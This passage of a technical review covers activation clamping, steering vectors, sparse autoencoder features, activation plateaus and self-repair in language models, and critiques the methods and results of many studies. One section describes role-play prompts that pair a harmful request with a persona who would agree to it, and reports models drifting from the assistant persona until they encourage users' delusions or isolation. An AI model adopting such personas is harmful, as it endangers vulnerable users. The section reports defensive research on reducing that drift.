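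"Easier" here refers to the strength of the intervention and its side effects. On one set of questions, steering Gemma 2 2B restored recall in up to 66% of cases but induced copying in at most 34%. The system prompt also told the models to copy an answer from the passage if there was one, which could have made copying easier to trigger.

Other results don't show a consistent asymmetry. On NQ-Swap, steering with Lou and colleagues' direction shifted Llama 23 percentage points towards memory or 6 towards the passage, while it shifted Qwen3-8B 8 points towards memory or 19 towards the passage. Lou and colleagues steered at the last token, where Farahani and colleagues could not restore recall, so the position that works may depend on the direction and the model.

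### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes to a prompt can have a larger effect than any of these interventions. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London." Rewording the question alone changed how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. The largest change occurred in Qwen3-14B, when "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" was replaced with "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

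Text between the statement and the question also had large effects. In Pythia 2.8B, adding 128 tokens of unrelated prose there raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%, but in several Qwen3 and Ministral models the same change lowered it.

Tighidet and colleagues always repeated the wording of the false statement exactly, which should strongly encourage copying. If the prompt asked a question instead, their clamp might change more answers, or shift them in the other direction. Repeating the experiment with several wordings while clamping the same neurons would show how much the result depends on the template.

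## Clamping learned features and directions

Unlike the direction that Minder and colleagues trained to switch one behaviour, sparse autoencoder features are not trained to control any particular behaviour. A researcher can guess what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is active, but needs to clamp it to find out whether it affects the model's output.

### Setting one feature

Templeton and colleagues clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet by changing one feature inside the autoencoder's reconstruction and adding the reconstruction error back. The decoder only adds up fixed directions, so the result is simple. If x is the residual stream vector, fⱼ the feature's ordinary activation, c its clamped value and dⱼ its direction, with a length of 1, the new vector is

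x′ = x + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ

The rest of the reconstruction cancels out, so the autoencoder's imperfections don't disturb the run by themselves.

The formula also shows that a very high clamp is almost the same as adding a steering vector. Suppose a feature's activation never exceeds 4 on ordinary text. Clamping it to 40, 10 times its maximum, adds 40dⱼ where the feature is inactive and 36dⱼ where it is strongest, so every token receives nearly the same vector. Clamping the feature to zero, by contrast, changes only the tokens where the feature was active.

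### What clamped features can do

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature outside its observed range to get a visible effect. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, while the clamp changes only one. Values outside that range may also push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

Two of their features concern computer code. One is active on many kinds of programming error, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. The other is active on functions that add numbers.

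| Feature | Clamped to (multiples of its maximum) | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code errors | 3 | A correct program | The model wrote an error message |
| Code errors | −5 | A program with a misspelt variable name | The model gave the output of the corrected program |
| Addition | 5 | A function that multiplies 1 by 2 | The model answered 3 and described the function as a sum |

The two code-error results are convincing as a pair because a clamp that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce a false error message at one setting and hide a real error at the other. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often clamping a feature has the expected effect.

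Templeton and colleagues also compared features with steering vectors made from one or two examples of each concept. The steering vectors worked in only two of seven cases where clamping a feature had worked. This comparison favoured features because it included only cases where they had succeeded. The researchers add that steering vectors may do as well or better with more examples.

A feature's activation is a poor guide to its importance. On two prompts, how active a feature was had a correlation of only 0.12 with how much removing it changed the output. An estimate based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, had a correlation of about 0.81. Choosing the most active features to clamp can therefore miss those that affect the output most.

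### Strength and side effects

A clamp may produce the intended behaviour and still damage unrelated predictions. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, measured such side effects in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. ScopeSAE is an autoencoder that reads a different layer for each token, choosing the one that a gradient-based score rates as most important to the prediction. The researchers compared it with four other designs, using four measures:

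- The perplexity ratio is the model's perplexity with the intervention divided by its ordinary perplexity.
- The entropy change is the absolute difference in output entropy, averaged over tokens.
- Hidden-state similarity is the cosine similarity between the final-layer activations with and without the intervention.
- Top-token preservation is the share of positions where the most likely token stays the same.

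They added a fixed amount to a feature's activation instead of setting it to a value, although they call the resulting text "clamped". The first four rows of the table show each measure when the added amount was 20, divided by the same measure when it was 10. The last row shows how far each autoencoder's reconstruction moved the model's predictions before they changed any features.

| Measure | ScopeSAE | TopK | RouteSAE | ReLU | Gated |
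|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity ratio | 1.60 | 4.34 | 1.98 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Entropy change | 1.73 | 1.75 | 1.99 | 2.64 | 2.65 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 2.08 | 2.15 | 2.52 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Top-token preservation | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| KL divergence from reconstruction alone | 495 | 109 | 83 | 651 | 659 |

ScopeSAE has the smallest growth on every measure, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that its interventions are the easiest to control. Doubling the strength multiplied perplexity by roughly 1.60 with ScopeSAE, an increase of log₂ 1.60 = 0.68 bits per token, compared with 2.1 bits with TopK.

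But a ratio does not show the starting level. A perplexity ratio that grows from 1 to 1.6 and one that grows from 10 to 16 would both appear in the table as 1.60, although the second model was already badly damaged. An intervention that did nothing at either strength would score a perfect 1.00 for perplexity.

The starting level matters because Zeng and colleagues did not add the reconstruction error back, so their intervention replaced the original activation with an imperfect copy as well as changing a feature. The last row shows that this replacement alone disturbed the predictions much more with ScopeSAE than with TopK or RouteSAE. The values apparently sum the divergence over many tokens, which is why they are so large. The three designs with the highest KL divergence also have the smallest growth in perplexity, perhaps because the replacement had already damaged their predictions more.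 This can't explain all the results, since ReLU and Gated have the largest growth on the other three measures.

Similarity and preservation should both fall as an intervention gets stronger, so dividing the value at 20 by the value at 10 should give less than 1. The published figures in both rows are all above 1. The researchers may have divided the other way round, or compared how far each value fell short of 1.

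An absolute entropy change also hides its direction. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, for an entropy of 0.88 bits, and three different interventions change this prediction:

| New prediction | Entropy change (bits) | Absolute change (bits) | Same top token? | KL divergence from new to old (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | −0.56 | 0.56 | Yes | 0.14 |
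| 0.54, 0.27, 0.19 | +0.56 | 0.56 | Yes | 0.29 |
| 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 0 | 0 | No | 1.57 |

The absolute change in entropy does not distinguish an intervention that makes the model overconfident from one that makes it hesitant. It also does not detect an intervention that changes the model's answer but leaves entropy the same. Also reporting the signed change would separate the first two cases, and top-token preservation or KL divergence would detect the third.

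Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the features steer responses in the right direction. They chose features that were more active on either helpful or harmful responses, then had GPT-4o compare responses with and without the intervention. With ScopeSAE, the altered responses won 62.5% of comparisons when the researchers strengthened helpful features and 35.0% when they suppressed them. The pattern reversed for harmful features. None of the other four designs showed the expected pattern in all four tests. However, the researchers used only 50 prompts per feature and direction, so a single feature with a true win rate of 50% could easily score between 40% and 60%. Many of the other designs' results were within that range.

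### The same feature in different contexts

Even a feature with a clear meaning can have different effects on different prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this in Gemma 2 2B with three types of autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features. They removed one feature at a time from prompts where it was active and recorded the change in every logit. They used the autoencoder's reconstruction for the runs both with and without the feature, so the removed feature was the only difference between them.

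Removing a feature always changes the residual stream along the same direction, dⱼ. The later layers process that change together with the rest of the prompt, so the effect on the logits can point in a different direction each time. The researchers measured the consistency of these effects by their average cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts:

C = average of (Δₐ · Δ_b) / (‖Δₐ‖ ‖Δ_b‖)

where Δₐ and Δ_b are the logit changes on prompts a and b. Suppose that removing a feature lowers only the logit of "France" on three different prompts. The three changes point the same way, so C is 1. If removing another feature lowers "apple" on one prompt, "car" on the next and "chair" on the third, C is 0. Yet the second feature might have a perfectly consistent job, such as helping the model copy a word from the prompt.

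Hoang and colleagues therefore studied two groups of features. One group was consistently active in tasks where the model copies a word, applies a rule given in the prompt, or translates a word after a few examples. The other came from a method for finding features that can change which country the model associates with a city. The table combines the results for the three autoencoders and leaves out features with fewer than eight usable prompts.

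| Pattern of effects across prompts | Copying, rule and translation features | City and country features |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 (1%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| Variation within a few dimensions | 3 (1%) | 2,032 (19%) |
| Two opposite directions, or several separate ones | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| Spread over many dimensions | 74 (31%) | 2,589 (24%) |
| None of the defined patterns | 159 (67%) | 5,960 (56%) |

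Almost no feature had a single consistent effect. The exact shares depend on the thresholds for each pattern, and more than half of the features fitted no pattern. The measure also counts a uniform shift of all logits, which doesn't affect the probabilities. The study covered one small model at one layer, but the result is a reason not to describe a feature's effect from a few prompts.

Inconsistent effects don't mean that the features are unimportant. In a separate test, Hoang and colleagues removed each task's whole set of features at once, this time keeping the reconstruction error. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. As a control, they removed equally large sets of other features with similar activity. These are the results for the TopK autoencoder:

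| Task | Features removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after removing control features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a repeated phrase | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Give the label assigned to certain words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

The chosen sets did more damage than the controls in all four tasks and with all three autoencoders. The model relied on these features, although clamping one would not promote any particular answer.

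These experiments removed features that were active at their ordinary levels, whereas Templeton and colleagues often clamped features far above their maximum activations. A high clamp may have a more consistent effect because the added vector is larger than everything else in the residual stream. If so, we could learn little about a feature's usual contribution from the effect of a strong clamp.

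### Features and calibration

Entropy neurons affect a model's confidence, and individual features might too. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, removed 300 autoencoder features one at a time while a model answered multiple-choice questions. They chose features whose activity was related to errors in the model's answer probabilities.

They measured calibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they grouped answers by the model's confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighting each group by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points.

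Removing one feature changed the calibration error by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. For the middle half of the features, the individual changes were also small, between −0.005 and 0.028 points. Steering with several features at once didn't help either. Using the 128 features that had seemed most useful lowered accuracy by 0.12 points and raised the calibration error by 0.14.

Miao and colleagues conclude that information about correctness is spread over many features. Their method, CORAL, uses a small separate network to extract this information. For each answer option, the network receives the model's average activation and predicts the gap between the ideal probability (1 for the right option and 0 for the others) and the model's probability. CORAL then adds each predicted gap to the model's probability for that option. For example, if the model assigns four options 0.50, 0.30,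 0.15 and 0.05, and the predicted gaps are −0.20, 0.30, −0.05 and −0.05, the new probabilities are 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.

On questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, CORAL raised the accuracy of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters from 50.8% to 54.0% and cut its calibration error from 22.1 to 6.2 points. An existing method for steering with autoencoder features left both almost unchanged.

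CORAL's success shows that the activations contain usable information about which answers are right, but not that changing those activations would improve the model. CORAL leaves the forward pass unchanged and corrects the probabilities afterwards. Its network also learned from thousands of questions with known answers, so a fairer comparison would use the same questions to learn a direction and then clamp that direction inside the model.

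The experiment also doesn't rule out that a group of features controls confidence. If several features carry the same signal, removing any one of them may have little effect. Hoang and colleagues found large effects on accuracy when they removed sets of features together, and the same test could be run for calibration.

### Errors that clamping did not correct

A model's activations can contain information that its answer does not reflect. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied this with 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of the 144 hazards, but a simple classifier trained on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98.

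The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They clamped the top 20 to their average level in the hazards the model had detected, and then to twice that level. Neither clamp corrected any of the 79 missed hazards or changed any of the 65 correct detections. Clamping 20 random features had no effect either.

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. There are simpler explanations:

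- The autoencoder was probably poor. Its training data contained only 62,662 token activations, compared with about 100 million tokens for ScopeSAE. An average of 1,455 features were active on each token, while Templeton and colleagues' much larger autoencoders had fewer than 300.
- The clamp may have changed very little. If the model already represented the missed cases as hazardous, the 20 features may have been close to the target level before the clamp.
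- The researchers recorded only whether certain keywords appeared in the response. A change in the model's probabilities could have gone unnoticed.

Comparing the next-token distributions with and without the clamp would help distinguish between these explanations. A KL divergence near zero between them, despite a large change at layer 14, would be evidence that later layers compensated for the clamp. If the clamp barely changed layer 14, compensation would not be needed to explain the small effect on the output.

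Basu and colleagues had more success with another intervention. They took the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards at layer 23 and added a multiple of it at the last token. At a strength of 1, this corrected 5 missed hazards and lost 5 correct detections. At a strength of 10, it corrected 19 and lost 4. Changing activations could therefore correct some of the errors, although the researchers calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on. They didn't finish testing a random direction at the highest strength, but at half that strength it corrected 3 hazards and lost 9.

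The gap between what the model represented and what it wrote may also be smaller than it seems. A better rule for reading the responses raised the share of detected hazards from 45% to 73%. The design of the dataset may also have raised the classifier's score. A physician wrote half of the descriptions and the other half were real messages from patients, but 132 of the 144 hazards were in the physician's half. A classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would have an AUROC of 0.83. Testing the classifier within each half would show how much it had learned about the hazards themselves.

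### A floor on the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* tested range clamping on the direction that separates a chatbot's default persona from other characters. To find this direction, the researchers asked models to play 275 characters, from a consultant to a ghost, and answer 240 questions as each one. They averaged the activations for each character. The direction is the default assistant's average activation minus the mean of these character averages.

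If v is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the threshold, the rule at each token is

h′ = h + max(τ − v·h, 0)v

The clamp raises the projection to τ when it is lower and otherwise changes nothing. The researchers tested ranges of neighbouring layers and four thresholds in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The best results came from clamping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71).

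They measured the rate of harmful responses to 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful request with an instruction to play a character who would agree to it. The floor reduced that rate by nearly 60%, according to the paper. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports a reduction of roughly 50% in its summary.

To check whether the models lost other abilities, the researchers ran four benchmarks: 541 problems on following instructions, 1,400 on general knowledge, 1,000 on school mathematics and 171 on emotional intelligence. Overall performance did not fall, and some scores rose slightly. The researchers chose the best settings by summing the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. They also chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the reported trade-off probably looks somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

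The best threshold was close to the default assistant's average projection, so roughly half of ordinary assistant responses would fall below it unless the projections are very unevenly distributed. The floor therefore probably acts often in normal conversations, although Anthropic describes the method as a light touch that intervenes only when activations leave their normal range. The benchmark results suggest that these changes are mostly harmless. Measuring the share of tokens that the floor changes, and how much output entropy changes at those tokens, would test this directly.

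A model can still play characters with the floor in place. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. With the floor, Qwen accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. In longer conversations without the floor, models gradually drifted away from the assistant persona and began to encourage a user's delusions or social isolation. With it, they replied more cautiously and suggested contact with other people.

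In these comparisons, the researchers replayed the user's original messages regardless of what the model had replied, but a real user might have reacted differently to the more cautious answers. In many of the conversations, a language model played the user. The researchers also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, and Llama 3.3 has none. It is therefore unclear whether a floor on the final answer's activations would be enough when a model has already worked out a harmful plan in its reasoning.

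## How much disturbance the forward pass absorbs

Basu and colleagues clamped 20 hazard features and no answer changed, possibly because later layers absorbed the disturbance. Some researchers study this absorption by gradually moving an activation away from its usual value and recording when the output starts to change. Others remove a component and measure how much of its contribution later components restore.

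### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token texts and took the residual stream vector at the last position, just before the second layer. They rotated this vector towards random directions without changing its length, then recomputed the rest of the forward pass. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat stretch an activation plateau. The plateau did not appear when they started from artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution.

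Part of the flatness comes from using KL divergence as the main measure of change. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that KL divergence gives a step-like curve even when the activation moves in a straight line right before the unembedding, where no layers remain to absorb the change. Suppose two tokens' logits differ by 4 in favour of the first token, and the gap moves steadily to 4 in favour of the second. A quarter of the way through, the KL divergence from the original prediction is only about 0.1 bits, or 2% of its final value of 5.56 bits. But plateaus also appear in the L2 (straight-line) distance between late-layer activations, so KL divergence doesn't fully explain them.

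Giglemiani and colleagues used that distance to compare real activations with synthetic ones, which they built by replacing each active autoencoder feature with another that is active about as often. Real activations had the flattest plateaus, and these synthetic ones had the steepest. A version that also copied the angles between the strongest feature and the others had flatter plateaus, but only about as flat as those of random points. A plausible set of features is therefore not enough to produce a plateau.

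### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another. They recorded the residual stream vectors a and b after the first layer, at the last position of two prompts. They then ran the first prompt again, replacing a with

a + α(b − a)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final-layer activation moved from its ordinary value.

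Two prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", and one ended with "very" and the other with "in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. When the prompts had similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the stream contains stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts share a region. The straight curves are weak evidence that similar prompts share a region. Prompts in one region should also have similar outputs, and checking this requires the original distances, but the plots divide every distance by its final value.

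Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump became steeper as training progressed and as models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Untrained models had nearly straight curves. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect to the MLPs of GPT-2 Large. When they clamped each MLP's output to its average over the interpolation steps, the plateaus disappeared. Clamping the attention outputs in the same way changed little. The plateaus also remained after Baroni and colleagues had removed layer normalisation from the model.

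The plateaus formed gradually, flattening further with each layer. Suppose every layer moves a point at position α on the path between two activations to 3α² − 2α³. A point at 0.3 moves to 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three, while a point at 0.5 stays there. The effect of an early clamp is therefore more likely to disappear than that of an equally large clamp near the output.

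### Feature directions and their mixtures

If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the feature directions must overlap, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. In theory, a network that computes with such features has to suppress this scattered noise while still responding to features that are truly active. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested a prediction of this theory, that a push along one feature direction should affect the output more than an equally large push divided between two.

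Their main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and 30 five-token web texts. They clamped the residual stream vector a, at the last position in layer 2, to

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

where u is a unit vector at right angles to a. This rotates the activation by an angle θ without changing its length. They measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, and took the median over the texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance crosses a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response that the less responsive direction reached on its own.

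They then rotated towards mixtures, u = cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂, and fitted an exponent p to the plateau-breaking angles θ(φ):

(sin θ(φ) cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ(φ) sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles at which each direction alone breaks the plateau. If both are 20°, an even mixture also breaks the plateau at 20° when p is 2. The angle rises to 21.0° when p is 2.3, 22.6° when p is 3, and 28.9° as p goes to infinity, where each direction has an independent threshold.

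If p is 2, the response depends on a quadratic form, which has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the stream has dimensions. A quadratic form cannot favour more features than there are dimensions over their mixtures, so the proposed error correction requires p to be above 2.

The study compared three kinds of candidate feature with three controls. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions are optimised for the largest effect on a later layer. The autoencoder directions belong to the 33 most active features. Among the controls, principal components are the directions in which activations vary most, and random differences are averages of the differences between unrelated activations. The last column, calculated from the median, shows how much larger sin θ must be for an even mixture.

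| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |

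The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions. Their average exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across five other models and changes of layer, text and measure. It fell steadily to about 2 as the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones. The MELBO interval, by contrast, overlaps the interval for random differences.

The effect is small, since a mixture of contrastive directions needs a perturbation less than 5% larger. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent p is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones. This makes their argument plausible, though the toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function.

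The results show that the model treats some directions differently from their mixtures, but they don't establish why. The model may have learned to be robust to disturbances in general, or it may return disturbed activations to the region where ordinary ones lie. A commenter on the 2024 report argued that plateaus should appear in any model that works correctly and represents concepts as directions, even if it has no more features than dimensions. A high exponent is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary work, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

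Random directions may also be too weak a control for steering experiments. In GPT-2 Small, Giglemiani and colleagues pushed activations in steps of equal length. The output changed fastest after about 41 steps on average when they pushed towards another real activation, and after 52 when they pushed towards a random point. A steering vector built from real activations could therefore have a larger effect than a random vector of the same length, even if the concept it supposedly represents is irrelevant. Differences between randomly chosen real activations are a better control than random directions.

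### Self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* measured what happens when a whole attention layer loses its contribution. The researchers ran Google DeepMind's 32-layer Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts and calculated each layer's direct effect on the top token's logit, meaning the part of its effect that passes straight to the unembedding. They then replaced one layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts and recalculated the direct effects of later layers.

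In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla 7B compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected teaches models to do this.

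Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They replaced each head's output in Pythia 1B over a million tokens and found partial repair of many heads. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the original contribution.

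Some of this repair requires no response from any later head or MLP. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation enlarges what remains. With S and S′ as the divisor before and after, and no other component responding,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. They treat the figure as rough, and it may be too high because they counted negative percentages as zero. They recommend either freezing the normalisation scale or avoiding zero clamps, which can change the divisor a lot.

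Another part comes from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons that do this differ from prompt to prompt.

### Opposition in the ordinary run

Such cancellation is common even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This pattern emerged during pretraining, and when the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed in response. GPT-2 lacks the pattern but still repairs itself,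 so the pattern cannot explain all self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is the release of opposition that already exists. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the difference between the logits for "true" and "false". The researchers clamped these core neurons to a series of values and expressed each value v as a dose:

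λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on a statement and on its opposite, and Δ is the second activation minus the first. A dose λ of 1 is the ordinary run, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the activation from the opposite statement. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later neuron or direction was close to linear in the dose, own + γλ. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these worked against the core neurons. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise, but this pattern was not found.

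The formula also shows that clamping to zero can give different neurons very different doses. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, clamping it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, well past the false statement's value. If the activations are 2.2 and 1.8, the dose is −10.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests. Ahmad and colleagues swap a neuron's value for its value on a matched statement, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream, whereas Rushing and Nanda remove a head, which usually does. Ahmad and colleagues also test most of their models on only one task, which has a one-word answer.

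### Reading a null result

A clamp with no visible effect may mean that the unit is unused, that the change stayed on a plateau, or that later layers compensated. If the clamp did change the activation and the output measure was sensitive enough, three further measurements help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Increase the dose | Freeze later components at their ordinary outputs | Clamp possible backups too |
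|---|---|---|---|
| Unused on these prompts | No change within the ordinary range | No change | No additional effect |
| Plateau | Little change, then a jump | Change appears at smaller doses | Possible jump if the combined change crosses a boundary |
| Compensation | Small change, roughly proportional to the dose | Larger change | Often more than the sum of the separate effects |

Freezing alone cannot distinguish a plateau from compensation, because freezing the MLPs removes both. The shape of the response to increasingly large disturbances is more informative. Freezing every later component also hides the effect of any unit that works only through those components, so it is better to freeze only the suspected compensators.

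Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show why joint clamping is sometimes necessary. They tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like the John and Mary example, where three attention heads help to write the correct name. Removing all three changed the gap between the two names' logits, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. When the researchers removed the three heads and froze the backups they had identified, the gap shrank sharply.

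They also prove that a backup that does nothing in the ordinary run can look identical to an unused unit in every measurement of that unit alone. Their method therefore measures how much the effect of clamping each candidate grows after the main heads are removed. It scored a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, while the best method that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time.

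Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such backups are dormant, because seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit followed their straight line and opposed the main heads. Whether or not the backups are dormant, a small effect from one clamp is poor evidence that a head is unimportant.

Compensation still has to be shown in each case. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified for animacy and searched again, but found no strong compact backup. The search could have missed a backup spread over many components.

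### Disturbed activations and changed prompts

These results don't show that a model is robust to reworded or hostile prompts. A plateau surrounds one real activation, but a new prompt produces different activations, often at many positions, and these can lie in other stable regions. Changing "very" to "in" was enough to cross a boundary, and rewording the question had large effects in Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments. An attacker can search for the wording that has the most effect, whereas the plateau experiments used random or preselected directions. Testing robustness to prompts requires changing the input itself. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does this by measuring accuracy on inputs with 10%, 30% or 50% corruption.

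## Tests of whether clamping reveals the natural mechanism

Clamping an activation can change a model's answer without showing how the model normally produces its answers. The clamped state may lie outside the natural distribution, which is the set of internal states that the model reaches on ordinary inputs without intervention. Later layers may then respond in ways that they never do on real text, and the answer may change as the researcher predicted but through a pathway that the model doesn't otherwise use.

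### Zero, the mean and other values

The clamp value affects how far the model moves from its natural distribution. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case. In Llama 2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations in the residual stream at one layer, and at most four of them are far larger than the rest. The largest is about 2,000, or 10,000 times the median. These massive activations always occur in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They barely depend on the text. Over 100 passages, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141.

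Sun and colleagues clamped the massive activations at the layer where they first appear.

| Model | Clamp | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five question sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | Mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

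Guessing would score about 40% on these questions, so the zero clamp destroyed the models' abilities. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The models need the massive activations as constants, and later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that have them. A researcher who tried only zero might wrongly conclude that these activations carry vital information about the text, and one who tried only the mean might wrongly conclude that the models don't use them.

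For most activations, the choice between zero and the mean matters much less. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, clamped randomly chosen entries of the vectors that attention heads compute before their output matrix. They tried clamping them to zero, the mean, the most common value (the "peak") and values from a different input. The table shows next-token accuracy with half of these entries clamped.

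| Clamp value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Taken from random or generated text | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% |

Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that a clamp does damage both by removing information about the current text and by adding noise, since it takes the model out of its natural distribution. Every constant removes the same information, so differences between constants should come from the noise. On this reasoning, the peak, or most common value, is the most neutral value in these two models, but not in every case. With 90% of entries clamped in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, accuracy was 6.4% with the peak and 11.2% with zero. When Tighidet and colleagues clamped entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, the peak also changed far more answers than the mean did.

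Clamping activations to their values from another input did the most damage, even though the activations really take those values. The values carry information about the wrong text, which can cause errors in later layers. Half of the activations also represent one text and half another, a combination that may never occur naturally.

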